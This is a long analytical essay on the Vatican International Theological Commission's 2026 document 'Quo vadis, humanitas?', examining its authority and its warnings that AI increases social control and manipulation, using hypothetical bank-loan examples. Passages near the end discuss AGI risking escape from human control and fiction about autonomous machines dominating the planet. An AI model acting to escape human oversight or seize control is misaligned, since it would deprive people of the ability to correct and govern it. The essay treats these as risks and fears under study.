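# The Vatican's 2026 warnings of AI-enabled social control and manipulation in "Quo vadis, humanitas?"

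## What is "Quo vadis, humanitas?" and what authority does it have?

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* (Latin for "Where are you going, humanity?") is a Catholic theological study of what it means to be human at a time of rapid technological change. The International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican's doctrine office, published it on 4 March 2026. Most of its 164 numbered paragraphs are about Christian teaching on the human person, but it became widely known for a few sentences on artificial intelligence (AI), in which the Commission warns that social control and the risk of manipulation are increasing (para. 39). The authority of those sentences within the Catholic Church depends on who wrote them and on what the pope's approval of the text meant.

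### The Commission and the authors

Pope Paul VI founded the Commission in April 1969 on a proposal from the Synod of Bishops, an assembly that advises the pope. The Holy See's profile, *International Theological Commission*, describes its task as helping to examine doctrinal questions of major importance. The Commission works mainly for the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican department responsible for Catholic doctrine. The department's head, currently Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, is always the Commission's president. The pope appoints up to thirty theologians for five-year terms. They meet in full session at least once a year, do some work in smaller groups, and submit the results to the pope and the Dicastery "for its appropriate use".

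The smaller group for this text was a sub-commission under Javier Prades López. Its other members were Alberto Cozzi, Simon Francis Gaine, Carlos Maria Galli, Reinhard Huetter, Victor Ronald La Barrera Villarreal, Isabell Naumann, Josée Ngalula and Bernard Pottier. All are theologians, and some already worked on related subjects. Huetter, for instance, teaches systematic and philosophical theology and has written on theological anthropology, the study of the human person in the light of faith, according to Catholic News Agency. The Commission's rules allow a sub-commission to consult outside experts, including non-Catholics, but the text's preliminary note names none. The footnotes in the paragraphs on AI mostly cite earlier Vatican statements. The exceptions include an interdisciplinary volume by a research group attached to the Vatican's culture department and an MIT study of people who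 wrote essays with ChatGPT.

Pope Leo XIV named 24 new members to the Commission on 19 October 2026, and the Holy See Press Office's *Rinunce e nomine* (2026) lists their names and posts. Six members of the old Commission stayed on. Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV increases lay appointments to International Theology Commission* (2026) reports that Leo has asked the new group to study Church tradition and the way faith takes root in different cultures. The Commission therefore looks unlikely to produce a sequel on AI soon.

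### What the pope's approval means

The preliminary note describes how the text was prepared and approved. The sub-commission and the full Commission discussed the topic between 2022 and 2025, and the general secretary, Piero Coda, coordinated the work. Members approved the text unanimously and *in forma specifica* at the 2025 plenary session. It then went to Cardinal Fernández, who obtained Leo XIV's approval and authorised publication on 9 February 2026. Mares (2026) reported in *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, for the Catholic agency OSV News, that the 48-page document appeared about three weeks later.

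The Latin phrase describes the theologians' vote, not an act of the pope, and means that they adopted this particular text as the Commission's own. The Commission's statutes, which John Paul II put into permanent form in *Tredecim Anni* in 1982, distinguish this from a merely "generic" approval. Under Article 12, the Commission may publish a document that a majority of its members has approved, provided that the Holy See, the Church's central authority, has no difficulty with it. The vote on *Quo vadis, humanitas?* was unanimous. A text with only generic approval may still be published, but as the personal work of its authors, and it does not commit the Commission.

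Leo's approval goes somewhat beyond what Article 12 requires. The introductory note to the International Theological Commission's *Theology Today* (2011) records a vote *in forma specifica* and authorisation by the Commission's then president, Cardinal William Levada, but mentions no papal approval. The statutes, however, give no higher rank to a Commission text that the pope has approved. The natural reading is that Leo saw no obstacle to the Commission's publishing *Quo vadis, humanitas?* His approval did not make him its author or turn its contents into papal teaching.

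The Magisterium is the teaching authority of the pope and bishops, and the word also covers the teaching they issue under it. Theologians do not hold that authority. The International Theological Commission's earlier text, *The Ecclesiastical Magisterium and Theology*, defines the Magisterium as a task proper to the bishops in communion with the pope and treats the work of theologians separately. Under Article 1 of its statutes, the Commission offers "its help to the Magisterium". Catholic journalists generally describe it as an advisory body, as The Catholic Herald does in *Pope names members of Vatican's key advisory theology commission* (2026).

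The text probably does not share in the pope's ordinary magisterium, though there is an argument for ranking it that high. *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction on the role of theologians from what was then the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, says in paragraph 18 that documents which the Congregation issues and the pope expressly approves "participate in the ordinary magisterium" of the pope. The Commission sits within that office, now called a Dicastery, shares its head, and had the pope's approval for this text. But the Commission publishes under its own name and, according to the Dicastery's profile, works "according to the proper norms", meaning its own statutes. Cardinal Fernández authorised the publication as the Commission's president, not as an act of the Dicastery.

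An encyclical, a formal teaching letter from the pope, therefore carries much more authority than *Quo vadis, humanitas?*. In *Humani generis* (1950), Pius XII treated encyclicals as part of the pope's authentic teaching (collected in Zurbuch, 2023, *Assent to the Non-Definitive Magisterium*, a blog compilation of Church texts). A note from the doctrine office ranks below an encyclical, but under the 1990 instruction it shares in the pope's ordinary teaching authority if he has expressly approved it. The obvious comparison with *Quo vadis, humanitas?* is *Antiqua et nova*, the note on AI that the doctrine office and the Vatican's culture department issued together in January 2025 and that the Commission cites repeatedly. Catholics owe teaching of this kind, even when it is not definitive, what the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith calls "religious submission of will and intellect"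 (para. 23). The same instruction describes new proposals from theologians as an offering to the whole Church that may need many corrections before the Church can accept it (para. 11). A Catholic may therefore disagree with the Commission about AI without defying the pope.

Much of *Quo vadis, humanitas?* is quotation from popes and from the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965. A quoted passage keeps whatever authority it had in its original setting. Paragraph 31, for example, quotes at length from a message of Leo XIV on the digital revolution. But the lines in paragraph 39 on social control and manipulation are the Commission's own words, without a quotation or a footnote. Even a text of higher rank would settle less than one might expect. *Donum Veritatis* allows that Church authorities sometimes speak on questions with "contingent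 and conjectural elements", and that only time may separate these from the lasting principles (para. 24). Whether AI is increasing social control is surely such a question, and it has to be answered with evidence.

### The occasion and the four chapters

The Commission wrote "Quo vadis, humanitas?" to mark sixty years since *Gaudium et spes*, the Council's constitution of 7 December 1965 on the Church in the modern world. It considers *Gaudium et spes* the first document of its level to set out a systematic picture of the human being in the light of Christ (para. 7), and wanted to present that picture again in answer to newer questions. The anniversary helps explain why a text known as a warning about AI spends so long on family, belonging and prayer.

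After an introduction, each of the four chapters takes up one idea. The first is about development (paras 21–62). It reviews what popes since the Council have taught about technology, describes how technology is changing people's relationships with nature, one another, themselves and God, and criticises transhumanism and posthumanism. Its standard throughout is "integral development", a term of Catholic social teaching for the development of every person and of the whole person, rather than growth in wealth or technical power alone. The second chapter (paras 63–105) presents human life as a vocation, a call from God that each person answers in a particular time and place and among a particular people. The third (paras 106–127) is about identity, which the Commission regards as both a gift and a task, because people receive themselves from God and from others and then have to make something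 of what they have received. The fourth (paras 128–158) is about what the Commission calls the "dramatic" condition of human life, in which freedom can go wrong through sin and recover through grace. A short conclusion turns to Mary, the mother of Jesus, and to the poor, for whom the Commission expects the risks of technological development to be greatest (para. 164).

The Commission does not reject technology. It credits medical advances with gains in public health (para. 47) and digital media with new opportunities for independent information (para. 44). The Italian Catholic news agency SIR, in its summary of *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, likewise describes the aim as discernment, which means sorting what is good in these developments from what is harmful.

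### The main target: transhumanism and posthumanism

The Commission criticises two intellectual movements most strongly. It defines transhumanism as a philosophical movement whose followers believe that human beings can and should use science and technology to overcome their physical and biological limits, "in particular ageing and even death" (para. 14). On this view, people would take charge of their own evolution and might eventually redesign themselves. Transhumanists still put the human being at the centre, but they want to improve it and ultimately achieve individual immortality.

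Posthumanism, in the Commission's strict sense, no longer places the human at the centre (para. 15). Posthumanists doubt that any human form has a universal meaning that deserves to be preserved. They emphasise hybrids of human and machine, and see the boundary between the two as completely fluid. Roughly speaking, transhumanists want to enhance the human, while posthumanists question whether "the human" was ever a fixed thing. The Commission concedes that the definitions are unsettled and that some versions of transhumanism shade into posthumanism. Its footnotes cite Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil on transhumanism, and Rosi Braidotti and Cary Wolfe on posthumanism.

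The Commission says that transhumanism can express a presumption "both naive and arrogant", and that posthumanism can express a form of escapism that starts from a radical devaluation of the human. A transhumanist would probably accept the Commission's description of the programme but reject its account of the motives. In paragraphs 57 to 60, the Commission objects that both movements begin from a negative judgement on the human condition, pursue an elitist idea of perfection, could split humanity into an enhanced class and a class left behind, and see religion mainly as an obstacle to research. It agrees with them that the desire to go beyond oneself belongs to human nature (para. 23), but argues that no technique can fulfil this desire and that Christians receive the transformation from God as a gift (paras 24 and 161).

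### The place of AI in the text

The Commission names AI in only 11 of the document's 164 paragraphs, about 7 per cent, and in some of those it appears only in passing, in a list beside biotechnology and robotics or in a quotation from the pope. The substantive discussion is in paragraphs 35 to 46, nearly all of which fall in a subsection of the first chapter about relationships with others in the digital world. The Commission treats AI as one of several things that change how people relate to each other and understand themselves, and it declines to analyse AI's different technical forms (para. 37).

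"Quo vadis, humanitas?" draws one technical distinction, between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI usually means AI built for particular tasks. The Commission describes it as AI that processes large amounts of data quickly, using algorithms that carry out complex analysis and calculate probabilities. The category includes systems that generate their own training data and refine their own internal processes, and the Commission notes that such AI is already widespread in civilian and military use (para. 37). It describes AGI as a future technology that could replace "all computational and operational aspects of human intelligence" (para. 38). The Commission expects AGI to depend on extremely fast computing, which quantum processors would make possible.

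The distinction is useful but rough. General-purpose language models, in which a single system can write, translate and program, are hard to place on either side of it. They also run on conventional chips, so the link between AGI and quantum processors looks like the weakest part of the definition. The Commission calls AGI "still far off", but in the same paragraph it leaves open whether AGI is a distant dream or an imminent innovation (para. 41).

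Little of this uncertainty matters for the warnings that made the news. In paragraph 39, the Commission refers simply to "AI" and describes the increase in social control and the risk of manipulation in the present tense. By contrast, it connects the possible loss of human control over a future technology with AGI (para. 38), and its doubts about automated decisions on loans, medical care and criminal sentences with narrow AI (para. 40).

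## How does the document say AI increases social control and manipulation?

The warning about social control and manipulation is one short sentence at the end of paragraph 39, but the reasoning behind it begins several paragraphs earlier. The International Theological Commission starts from a view it attributes to many people, that technology is "nothing more than a tool in our hands", so that it should be enough to tell good applications from harmful ones (para. 31). The Commission thinks that AI and other recent technologies make the matter harder than that, and it gives its reasons in paragraphs 32 to 39. It does not present them as a formal argument, but they fall into five steps:

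1. Tools condition the people who use them, and "intellectual technologies" do so more deeply than roads or trains (para. 32).
2. Digital technology is an environment in which people live, and no longer only a tool (para. 33).
3. AI pervades life, and the result is a "hyperconnected" world (para. 39).
4. In that world, human action becomes material to analyse and shape, for purposes of power or profit that are not always transparent (para. 39).
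5. Social control increases, and so does the risk of manipulation (para. 39).

The order of the sentences makes it fairly clear that the last claim follows from the others, though the Commission does not say so explicitly. Without that connection, the last claim would have no support.

### From motorways to a hyperconnected world

The Commission begins with tools in general, calling people's relationship with them "circular" (para. 32). People use tools to change the world, and the possibilities those tools offer change how people imagine and organise their lives. For example, motorways and high-speed railways let people work a long way from home, so jobs spread over a larger area and families organise their lives differently. Many people adopt this way of living because the transport makes it easier, even though nobody orders them to.

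The Commission believes the effect is greater with "intellectual technologies", its name for digital technology, social media and AI, which aim to enhance "what and how we think". People use these technologies to express themselves, form identities and maintain relationships, so the technologies change them more deeply than a shorter journey to work does (paragraph 33).

The Commission then describes digital technology as "a real living environment" that structures in its own way what people do and how they relate to each other. People can put down a tool like a hammer, and can with some effort live without a car, but it is much harder to stay out of an environment where employers, banks, schools and friends all expect to find them.

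This idea probably draws partly on *The Onlife Manifesto*, a volume of essays that the Commission cites here. Its publisher, Springer, describes information and communication technologies as "not just tools but rather social forces" in its announcement of the book, *How do information and communication technologies shape our Conditio humana?* (2014). In paragraph 39, the Commission puts quotation marks around "hyperconnected", a word that also appears in the book's subtitle, *Being Human in a Hyperconnected Era*. The Commission's footnote dates the volume to 2009, but the European Commission organised the underlying research project in 2012 and Springer published the results in 2014.

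Scholars were already describing the world as hyperconnected in 2014, years before most people had used a chatbot, so AI cannot be the only or original cause of hyperconnection. The internet and the smartphone came first. The Commission could more accurately say that AI intensifies hyperconnection, because it lets someone process the data that all the connections produce. The later argument does not depend on the stronger claim that AI caused it.

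### A close reading of paragraph 39

In the first sentence of paragraph 39, the Commission asks whether *homo faber* (the human being as maker) and *homo technologicus* (the human being as user of technology) can be a complete account of what a human being is. The question includes the argument's most sweeping factual claim, that AI "subtly saturates and determines every aspect of life", which the Commission does not defend there.

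The second sentence begins "The result is a 'hyperconnected' world", and it is not obvious what this is the result of. It may be the spread of AI, or the habit of thinking of human beings as nothing more than makers and users of technology. The second reading would fit the document as a whole, because the Commission is mainly interested in ideas about the human being. Most readers will take the first, however, and the rest of the paragraph makes sense on either. The same sentence contains the warning that economic, political, social and military processes risk becoming uncontrollable, which is a separate claim from the one about social control.

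In the third sentence, the Commission writes that people's action in this world "becomes material to be analysed and shaped". It does not say who does the analysing and shaping, and mentions only "power or market objectives that are not always transparent". It names no government, company or actual case. The words "not always" allow that some of those who shape behaviour are open about their aims.

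The next sentence made the news: "Social control and the risk of manipulation increase." The Commission states this as fact, though a reader could still take it as hypothetical because the previous sentence opens with "In such a world". The Italian text, which the Vatican (2026) published in its bulletin of 4 March, makes it fairly clear that the Commission is describing the world as it thinks it is now. In the Italian, the hyperconnected world has already come about ("Ne è risultato"), and the last sentence opens in the present tense ("Aumenta il controllo sociale").

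The sentence makes a stronger claim about social control, which the Commission says is increasing, than about manipulation, where it says only that the risk is increasing. To defend the claim about social control, one would have to show that some people or institutions have more control over how others behave. The claim about manipulation would hold if manipulation had become easier or more tempting, even if nobody had yet done more of it.

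The Commission never defines "manipulation" and uses the word in several senses. In paragraph 29, where it summarises Pope Francis's criticism of technocracy, it uses the word in the physical sense of working a raw material, describing people who treat the world as "a formless reality, entirely available for manipulation". Paragraph 42 refers to the frequent manipulation of news and personal data. In paragraph 39 the word most naturally means steering what people believe or do in ways that bypass their own judgement, but the physical sense is probably present too, because the previous sentence calls human action "material". The Commission uses similar language when it criticises reducing the body to "biological material" (para. 47) and treating created nature, persons included, as "matter to be transformed" (para. 50). In each case it objects to treating as raw material what ought to be respected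 for its own sake. On this view, analysing a person's behaviour in order to shape it would be wrong even if the person suffered no measurable harm.

### Two senses of "social control"

In paragraph 69, the Commission uses "social control" again in nearly the opposite sense, to mean society's control over its own world, a good thing that people are losing. It describes a world that "escapes practical understanding and social control" and ends up in the hands of huge bureaucracies with too much information and technological systems that nobody can govern. Individuals feel besieged by these systems and powerless to affect them.

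Sociologists have used the term in both ways. In the encyclopedia entry *Social Control*, Deflem (2017) traces it to late nineteenth-century American sociology, where it meant a society's capacity to regulate itself without force. Edward Alsworth Ross, who wrote the best-known early book on the subject in 1901, studied what holds an individualistic society together. His list included public opinion, law, belief, education, religion, art and social ceremony, according to Garland (2004) in another encyclopedia entry titled *Social Control*. Deflem explains that the Depression, the rise of fascism and two world wars made this picture of harmony hard to believe, and sociologists began to connect social control with authority, power and inequality. After the Second World War the term narrowed again, and most sociologists now use it for how societies define and respond to crime and deviance. Some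 recent work is on surveillance technology.

Others, such as Morris Janowitz, kept to the older meaning. He used "social control" for the capacity of a group or a whole society to regulate itself, and insisted that it did not imply coercion. The Commission did not define the term, although it has so many meanings that social scientists who use it must define it "or else invite misunderstanding", according to an entry on *Social Control* in New York University's law archive.

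In paragraph 39, the Commission must be using "social control" to mean the shaping and supervision of people's behaviour by those with power. If the term meant society's power to regulate itself, its increase would be good news, and it would make no sense to pair it with a growing risk of manipulation. The Commission's sense is also wider than the most common one in sociology today, because the mention of market objectives brings in companies that want to influence customers as well as authorities that want to deal with crime.

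The two paragraphs are compatible, because institutions can gain control over individuals while society loses control over the institutions. For example, a city might use software to decide which families its social workers should investigate, which would put those families under closer supervision. If the councillors did not understand how the software chose the families, the elected government would lose some control over its own social services. That would make it harder to correct problems with the supervision.

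### Hidden bias and automated decisions

In paragraph 40, the Commission worries that the data used to build narrow AI, the kind designed for specific tasks, may be unreliable, and that the criteria by which programmers process the data may be questionable. It adds that it is "unclear what biases or power systems influence the work". For "influence", the Vatican's Italian text uses "condizionano", which is related to the word in paragraph 32 for how tools condition their users. The English translation loses this connection. Biases and interests condition the people who build a system, which then conditions the people who use it. A prejudice in a programmer's assumptions or in old records could therefore affect people who don't know it is there.

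The Commission has "serious doubts" about automated decisions on providing medical care, granting loans, mortgages or insurance, handling criminal cases, and carrying out military attacks and police interventions. It has the same doubts about automated assessments of prisoners' conduct and likelihood of reoffending, which authorities use when they consider reducing a sentence. It gives no example of a real system and does not say how often such decisions go wrong. A footnote refers to Leo XIV's June 2025 message to a conference on AI, ethics and corporate governance.

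Only some of the items in this list illustrate the preceding sentence about social control. Police and prison authorities supervise behaviour, and lenders and insurers reward some kinds of behaviour and penalise others. But if a hospital's software wrongly refuses someone an operation, the harm is the missed operation, and if a military system picks the wrong target, people die. Neither harm comes from steering anyone's conduct. The Commission presumably objects to these uses because nobody should leave so grave a decision to a process whose criteria are obscure, which is a good objection but not evidence that social control is increasing.

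### The argument applied to a loan

Loans are a better test because they could plausibly involve both control and manipulation. In a hypothetical case, a bank uses AI to decide who gets a one-year loan of €10,000 and at what interest rate.

The scoring system affects the people around it before anyone intends to influence them. Applicants learn, or guess, that frequent overdrafts and changes of address count against them, and they begin to plan their lives around this. Loan officers begin to equate a reliable borrower with a good score. This is an example of the mutual conditioning described in paragraph 32. The data come from card payments, phone contracts and online purchases, so applicants cannot avoid producing them without dropping out of ordinary life. In this sense, digital technology is an environment. If other banks, landlords and insurers buy the same score, the world is also hyperconnected,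 because one late payment can count against someone in several places within days.

The bank can now analyse the applicant's past behaviour. If it wants only to avoid bad loans, it needs to predict only how likely the applicant is to fail to repay. If it wants to make as much money as possible from each applicant, it also has a reason to predict how likely the applicant is to accept an expensive offer.

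Two hypothetical loan applicants, Marta and Paolo, each have a 4 per cent chance of default. Marta compares offers carefully, while Paolo is short of time and worried about his rent. The bank earns the interest if the borrower repays and loses €5,000 if the borrower defaults. A loan at 8 per cent interest therefore brings in an average of €568 (0.96 × €800 − 0.04 × €5,000), and a loan at 14 per cent brings in €1,144. The bank multiplies these figures by the chance that the applicant accepts to find the expected profit from making an offer.

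| | Marta | Paolo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of accepting 8% interest | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of accepting 14% interest | 10% | 80% |
| Expected profit from offering 8% | €341 | €511 |
| Expected profit from offering 14% | €114 | €915 |

A system that maximises profit will offer Marta 8 per cent and Paolo 14 per cent. Nobody at the bank needs to wish Paolo ill or even know about it. Paolo sees only his own offer, so he cannot tell that he is paying more because of a prediction about his state of mind.

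The bank's score is a form of social control because, although the bank forbids nothing, people who need credit adjust how they spend, where they live and perhaps whom they share an account with. *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's (2026) encyclical on AI, describes this mechanism more fully than the Commission does. When every purchase and movement leaves a trace, he writes, those who hold the data gain the power "to profile, predict and influence behavior", often without people being fully aware of it (para. 171). He mentions access to credit as one of the opportunities at stake.

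It is less clear whether the bank has manipulated Paolo. The bank manipulates him if it uses what it knows to bypass his judgement, for instance by sending the offer on the evening his account runs out, adding a countdown clock and hiding the cheaper loan. A high price, even an unfair one, is not manipulation in itself, because Paolo might understand the offer and decide that he needs the money. The predictions in the table make manipulative tactics more profitable, which illustrates why the Commission speaks of an increased *risk* of manipulation.

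A reoffending score, by contrast, would give prisoners, who already live under state control, a further incentive to behave in whatever way the system measures. A prisoner might know exactly how the score works and still have no choice but to comply. Manipulation usually depends on secrecy but control does not, so an institution can increase one without increasing the other, although the Commission mentions them together.

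### How much of the argument is argued

The Commission properly argues for only one of the five steps, the claim that tools condition their users. It describes a mechanism and gives an example, and the claim is hard to deny. It also gives a reason why technologies of thought affect people more than technologies of transport, but it doesn't compare the two. A critic could reply that the car reshaped cities, courtship and the family about as deeply as social media has. The statement that digital technology is an environment is fairly persuasive, but it is closer to a description than an inference. The Commission offers no argument for the claims in paragraph 39.

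The document's claims also grow stronger without justification. In paragraph 32, tools condition their users "to some extent", but by paragraph 39 AI "determines every aspect of life". If that were true, no one could act on the document's warning. The stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own view that people form their identities through "free and responsible" decisions (para. 111, quoting an earlier Vatican declaration).

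The best reply is to read "determines" loosely. The Commission says that AI does this "subtly", which suggests influence more than compulsion, and influence is all the argument needs. If AI affects enough of what people see, are offered and have to deal with, whoever directs the AI can affect their behaviour, even if everyone remains free to resist. This weaker premise makes the argument more believable and still supports the same conclusion. As for the lack of evidence, theologians writing about human nature may reasonably start from a widely discussed trend, though someone else then has to confirm it.

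### Who holds the power

The argument has a more serious gap between the hyperconnected world and the increase in control. Control and manipulation require somebody with aims, the means to pursue them, and some advantage over the people affected. The Commission's first three steps describe effects that could occur without any such person, just as roads condition commuters without manipulating them.

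If Paolo had software as good as the bank's, it could collect offers from every lender, detect that his was unusually high, and warn him about the countdown clock. Paolo and the bank would be analysing each other. This world would be as hyperconnected and full of AI as the one in paragraph 39, yet lenders might well have less power over borrowers than they do today. The Commission itself credits digital media with protecting vulnerable people and exposing human rights violations (para. 44). So more AI does not automatically mean more social control. The argument needs the additional premise that the ability to analyse and shape behaviour belongs mainly to a few, and that everyone else cannot do the same in return.

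The phrase "power or market objectives" suggests who the Commission has in mind, but it does not explain why such people should gain more from AI than others do. Leo XIV explains this in his encyclical, published two months later. He argues that AI tends to amplify the power of those who already have money, expertise and access to data (para. 108). In many cases, large companies rather than states control platforms, data and computing power, and when only a few hold that control, it tends to escape public oversight (para. 95). He also observes that the leading developers are private and often transnational, with more resources than many governments (para. 5). If he is right, Paolo will not get software as good as the bank's, or will get it from a company with its own interests.

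This premise makes the argument much stronger, but does not fully cover police, prisons and armies. These are three of the Commission's own examples and usually belong to the state, while Leo is mostly concerned with private companies. The argument would also need to show that AI gives officials more power over citizens than it gives citizens over officials. That seems likely in countries with weak courts and newspapers, but it is less obvious elsewhere and may vary by agency.

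The claim of an "increase" is also hard to assess because the Commission does not say since when, or compared with what. Fifty years ago, local bank managers also judged applicants by their habits, families and reputation in the town, and they could be as intrusive as an algorithm. AI might replace some old forms of control while creating new ones. The most plausible defence of the claim is that an automated system can watch many more people, at much lower cost, and can combine information that used to be kept separately. This makes an overall increase likely, but only measurement could show that it has happened.

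### Influence that is not manipulation

Some influence on behaviour is harmless or good. Parents, teachers, judges and priests all try to shape how people act. Ross's list of the foundations of social order, which Garland reproduces, includes religion. A sceptic might ask why the Commission objects when a company or a government uses AI to do what the Church has done for centuries with sermons and confession.

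The Commission begins to answer this in paragraph 39, where it picks out two features: the aims are not always transparent, and the person's action is mere material. A preacher, at least in principle, says openly what he wants his listeners to do, and they can argue with him or leave. Paolo does not know what the bank's system is meant to achieve, and his opinion of that aim has no effect on the system. The distinction is a good one, but it also condemns a religious group that steers its members by hidden pressure, and it gives much less reason to object to a health service whose software openly reminds patients to take their medicine. If the Commission had stated the distinction as a test, readers could tell which uses of AI it considers manipulative.

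### Technology that is not neutral, and rules

The Commission doubts the view that technology is just a "tool", and writes of social media that "These are not neutral means" (para. 42). A reader could conclude that rules about how people use such technology are bound to fail because the trouble lies in the technology itself.

Laws can make a difference even if no technology is neutral, and the Commission does not claim otherwise. The Commission says motorways are not neutral either, and governments manage those with speed limits, planning law and driving tests. In *Views of Technology*, Barbour distinguishes people who see technology as a liberator, as a threat, or as an instrument of power. Barbour favours the last view, on which a technology's effects depend on the social context in which people design and use it. Laws are part of that context, so someone who holds this view can agree that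 no technology is neutral and still expect laws to affect the outcome.

Leo XIV takes much the same position. He writes that no technology is neutral in practice, because its character depends on the people who invent, fund, regulate and use it (para. 9). He thinks people must examine how a system is designed as well as whether it is used for good purposes (para. 104). He asks for decisions on matters such as credit to be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight" (para. 164). He says that "merely regulating" AI is not enough, because it must also be free from monopolistic control and open to debate (para. 110).

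The loan example shows the difference between a rule on use and a rule on design. A rule on use, such as a law against misleading applicants, would stop the bank from hiding the cheaper loan, but probably not from making the 14 per cent offer, which contains no false statement. A rule on design could forbid lenders to predict how likely an applicant is to accept a bad price. The bank could still estimate the risk of default, so Marta and Paolo, who pose the same risk, would get the same offer. But this rule would work only if an inspector could find out what the bank's system predicts, and the Commission points out that the algorithms of some systems "have not been disclosed to any public authority" (para. 36).

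## What does the document say could become uncontrollable?

The International Theological Commission mentions undisclosed algorithms to support the broader claim that algorithms are "not always controllable by individuals, and sometimes not even by companies or states" (para. 36). It returns to the loss of control three more times in the first chapter, in a different sense each time, without saying so.

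| Paragraph | What escapes control | Cause | When | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Algorithms | Secrecy, and inferences too complex to follow | Now | The Commission |
| 38 | The consequences of AGI | People give up their own abilities and rely on AI to repair what AI has done | In the future | The Commission for the risk, unnamed others for the "vicious circle" |
| 39 | Economic, political, social and military processes | Connection and acceleration | A present risk | The Commission |
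| 52–53 | Machines | Their own evolution | In an imagined future | Films and novels, as the Commission describes them |

Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another. For example, a bank that cannot explain its own credit scores has lost some control over an algorithm, but that is not a reason to expect machines to take over the planet.

### Algorithms that nobody can check

Secrecy could explain why individuals and states lack control over an algorithm, but not why a company would, because a company can inspect its own software. Paolo, the hypothetical borrower whose bank offers him a more expensive loan because he is likely to accept it, never sees the system that chose his offer. A regulator may not know how the system works either if the bank has not disclosed it.

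The explanation is probably at the end of paragraph 36, where the Commission says that AI proposes decisions based on "inferences that are unavailable to human calculation". The bank's engineers could read every line of code and still not know why Paolo's score fell in March, because the score depends on correlations among thousands of details. A law could address the secrecy by making the bank open its system to inspectors, but it would do less about the complexity, since the inspectors might not understand the score either.

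The claim sounds less dramatic in the Vatican's Italian text, which uses *controllabili* for "controllable." The verb *controllare* means to check or inspect as well as to govern, and a public authority cannot check an algorithm that nobody has shown it. In English, the same sentence can sound as if the algorithms were beyond anyone's control.

### The vicious circle

In paragraph 38, the Commission says that AGI could have profound consequences that "risk escaping human control" if people have "consciously weakened or abandoned" specific aspects of human intelligence. It therefore attributes the potential loss of control partly to people's own choices.

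Suppose a bank finds that AI judges loans better than its staff do. It lets its loan officers go and stops training new ones. Some years later, the system begins to refuse reliable customers in one part of the city. Nobody at the bank remembers how to assess a borrower, so the bank buys a second AI system to find and correct the first one's mistakes. Each such repair makes the bank more dependent on AI, and at some point it can no longer go back to human loan officers.

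The Commission says that "some", whom it does not name, expect people to ask AI to manage the problems AI has created, until the process becomes irreversible. It does not predict this itself. Some also present the process as almost necessary, like a natural process, though people who still have the relevant skills can decide to keep them. The Commission seems sceptical of this fatalism, because it adds that human beings would have caused the process.

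The Italian text again differs slightly, referring to the control "della ragione umana" (of human reason) where the English has only "human control". The difference is useful because people, like those at the bank in the example, could keep the legal and practical power to switch off a system and still be unable to judge whether they should.

### Processes that move too fast

In paragraph 39, a few lines before the warning about social control, the Commission says that economic, political, social and military dynamics are accelerating and risk becoming "uncontrollable and therefore ungovernable". This warning does not depend on any machine malfunctioning. The Commission gives no example and does not explain how AI speeds these dynamics up.

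AI systems could become uncontrollable by reacting to each other. Suppose twenty banks use AI to adjust their lending every few minutes. One system detects several missed payments in a small town and reduces lending there. The other systems detect the reduction, treat it as a sign of risk and lend less too. By evening no shop in the town can borrow, although each system has done what its owner wanted and each bank can explain its own part. The central bank has the authority to intervene but doesn't learn of the problem until the next morning. Two armies with automated defences could get into similar trouble, with much worse results, if each side's system responded to the other's movements before either government had met.

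The remedy would have to slow the process down or limit the connections. Better explanations of each algorithm or more obedient machines would not solve this problem. The Commission's claim is fairly modest, since it describes only a risk. But it lists four very different kinds of process together, and they may not be equally exposed, since computers can trade or fire missiles in less than a second while parliaments take months to pass a law.

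### Machines in films and novels

Paragraph 52 is the only passage in which something other than a human being takes control. In it, the Commission says that films, television, novels and music about the future often express a fear of machines whose uncontrollable evolution could produce "autonomous entities capable of determining the future and dominating the planet". The Italian phrase for "autonomous entities" is *soggettività autonome*, literally "autonomous subjectivities", which suggests beings with a point of view of their own.

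The Commission takes such stories fairly seriously. It says they capture hopes and risks acutely, and notes that films depicted epidemics long before Covid-19. It also says science fiction helps people become aware of difficult questions about human identity and destiny (para. 53). Most of the questions it then lists are about other people, including who will drive progress, whether a technocratic oligarchy will dominate, and whether the hidden interests of "some powerful lobby" could lead to devastating results. The Commission treats stories of a machine takeover as evidence of what people fear, and does not say whether the fear is justified.

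### Quantum processors

The Commission's link between AGI and future quantum processors (para. 38) is weak. A quantum processor uses quantum effects to solve certain problems in far fewer steps than a conventional chip. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) give the example of factoring a 2,048-bit number, a task relevant to cryptography. This would take a conventional supercomputer trillions of years but a quantum computer only hours. No human can factor such a number, so an AI system would not need to do so to match human intelligence.

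The link with quantum computing seems to be the Commission's own addition. The Commission cites paragraphs 7 to 12 of the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), among other sources, for its distinction between narrow AI and AGI. That passage defines AGI as "a single system capable of operating across all cognitive domains" and attributes the progress of AI to advances such as neural networks and specialised processors, but it does not mention quantum computers.

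Events since then fit the older text better, because developers were still using conventional chips for their advances up to late 2026. Even Spiropulu and Neven, who argue that AI and quantum computing will merge, write that the two "remain largely distinct technologies" today. Neven leads Google's quantum AI laboratory, so he has little reason to play down the connection.

Quantum computers could still become important to AI. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) proves that a small quantum computer could classify and simplify enormous sets of ordinary data, and that a conventional machine would have to be exponentially larger to match it. In theory, the method also avoids the slow work of loading the data and reading out the results. However, *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, reports that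 experts do not expect widespread commercial use of quantum machine learning within the next decade.

*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026) estimates when one quantum method of training AI would overtake conventional training. Under its assumptions, this happens only for models with more than 10²⁰ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and computing times of more than 10¹⁹ seconds. Those thresholds are a hundred million times the size of a trillion-parameter model and over twenty times the age of the universe. A better method could lower these figures, but for now they don't support the idea that AGI requires quantum hardware.

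The mistaken clause about quantum processors does not undermine the rest of paragraph 38, since the vicious circle does not depend on it. But a reader who took the clause literally might put off thinking about AGI until quantum computers were ready.

### How far off AGI is

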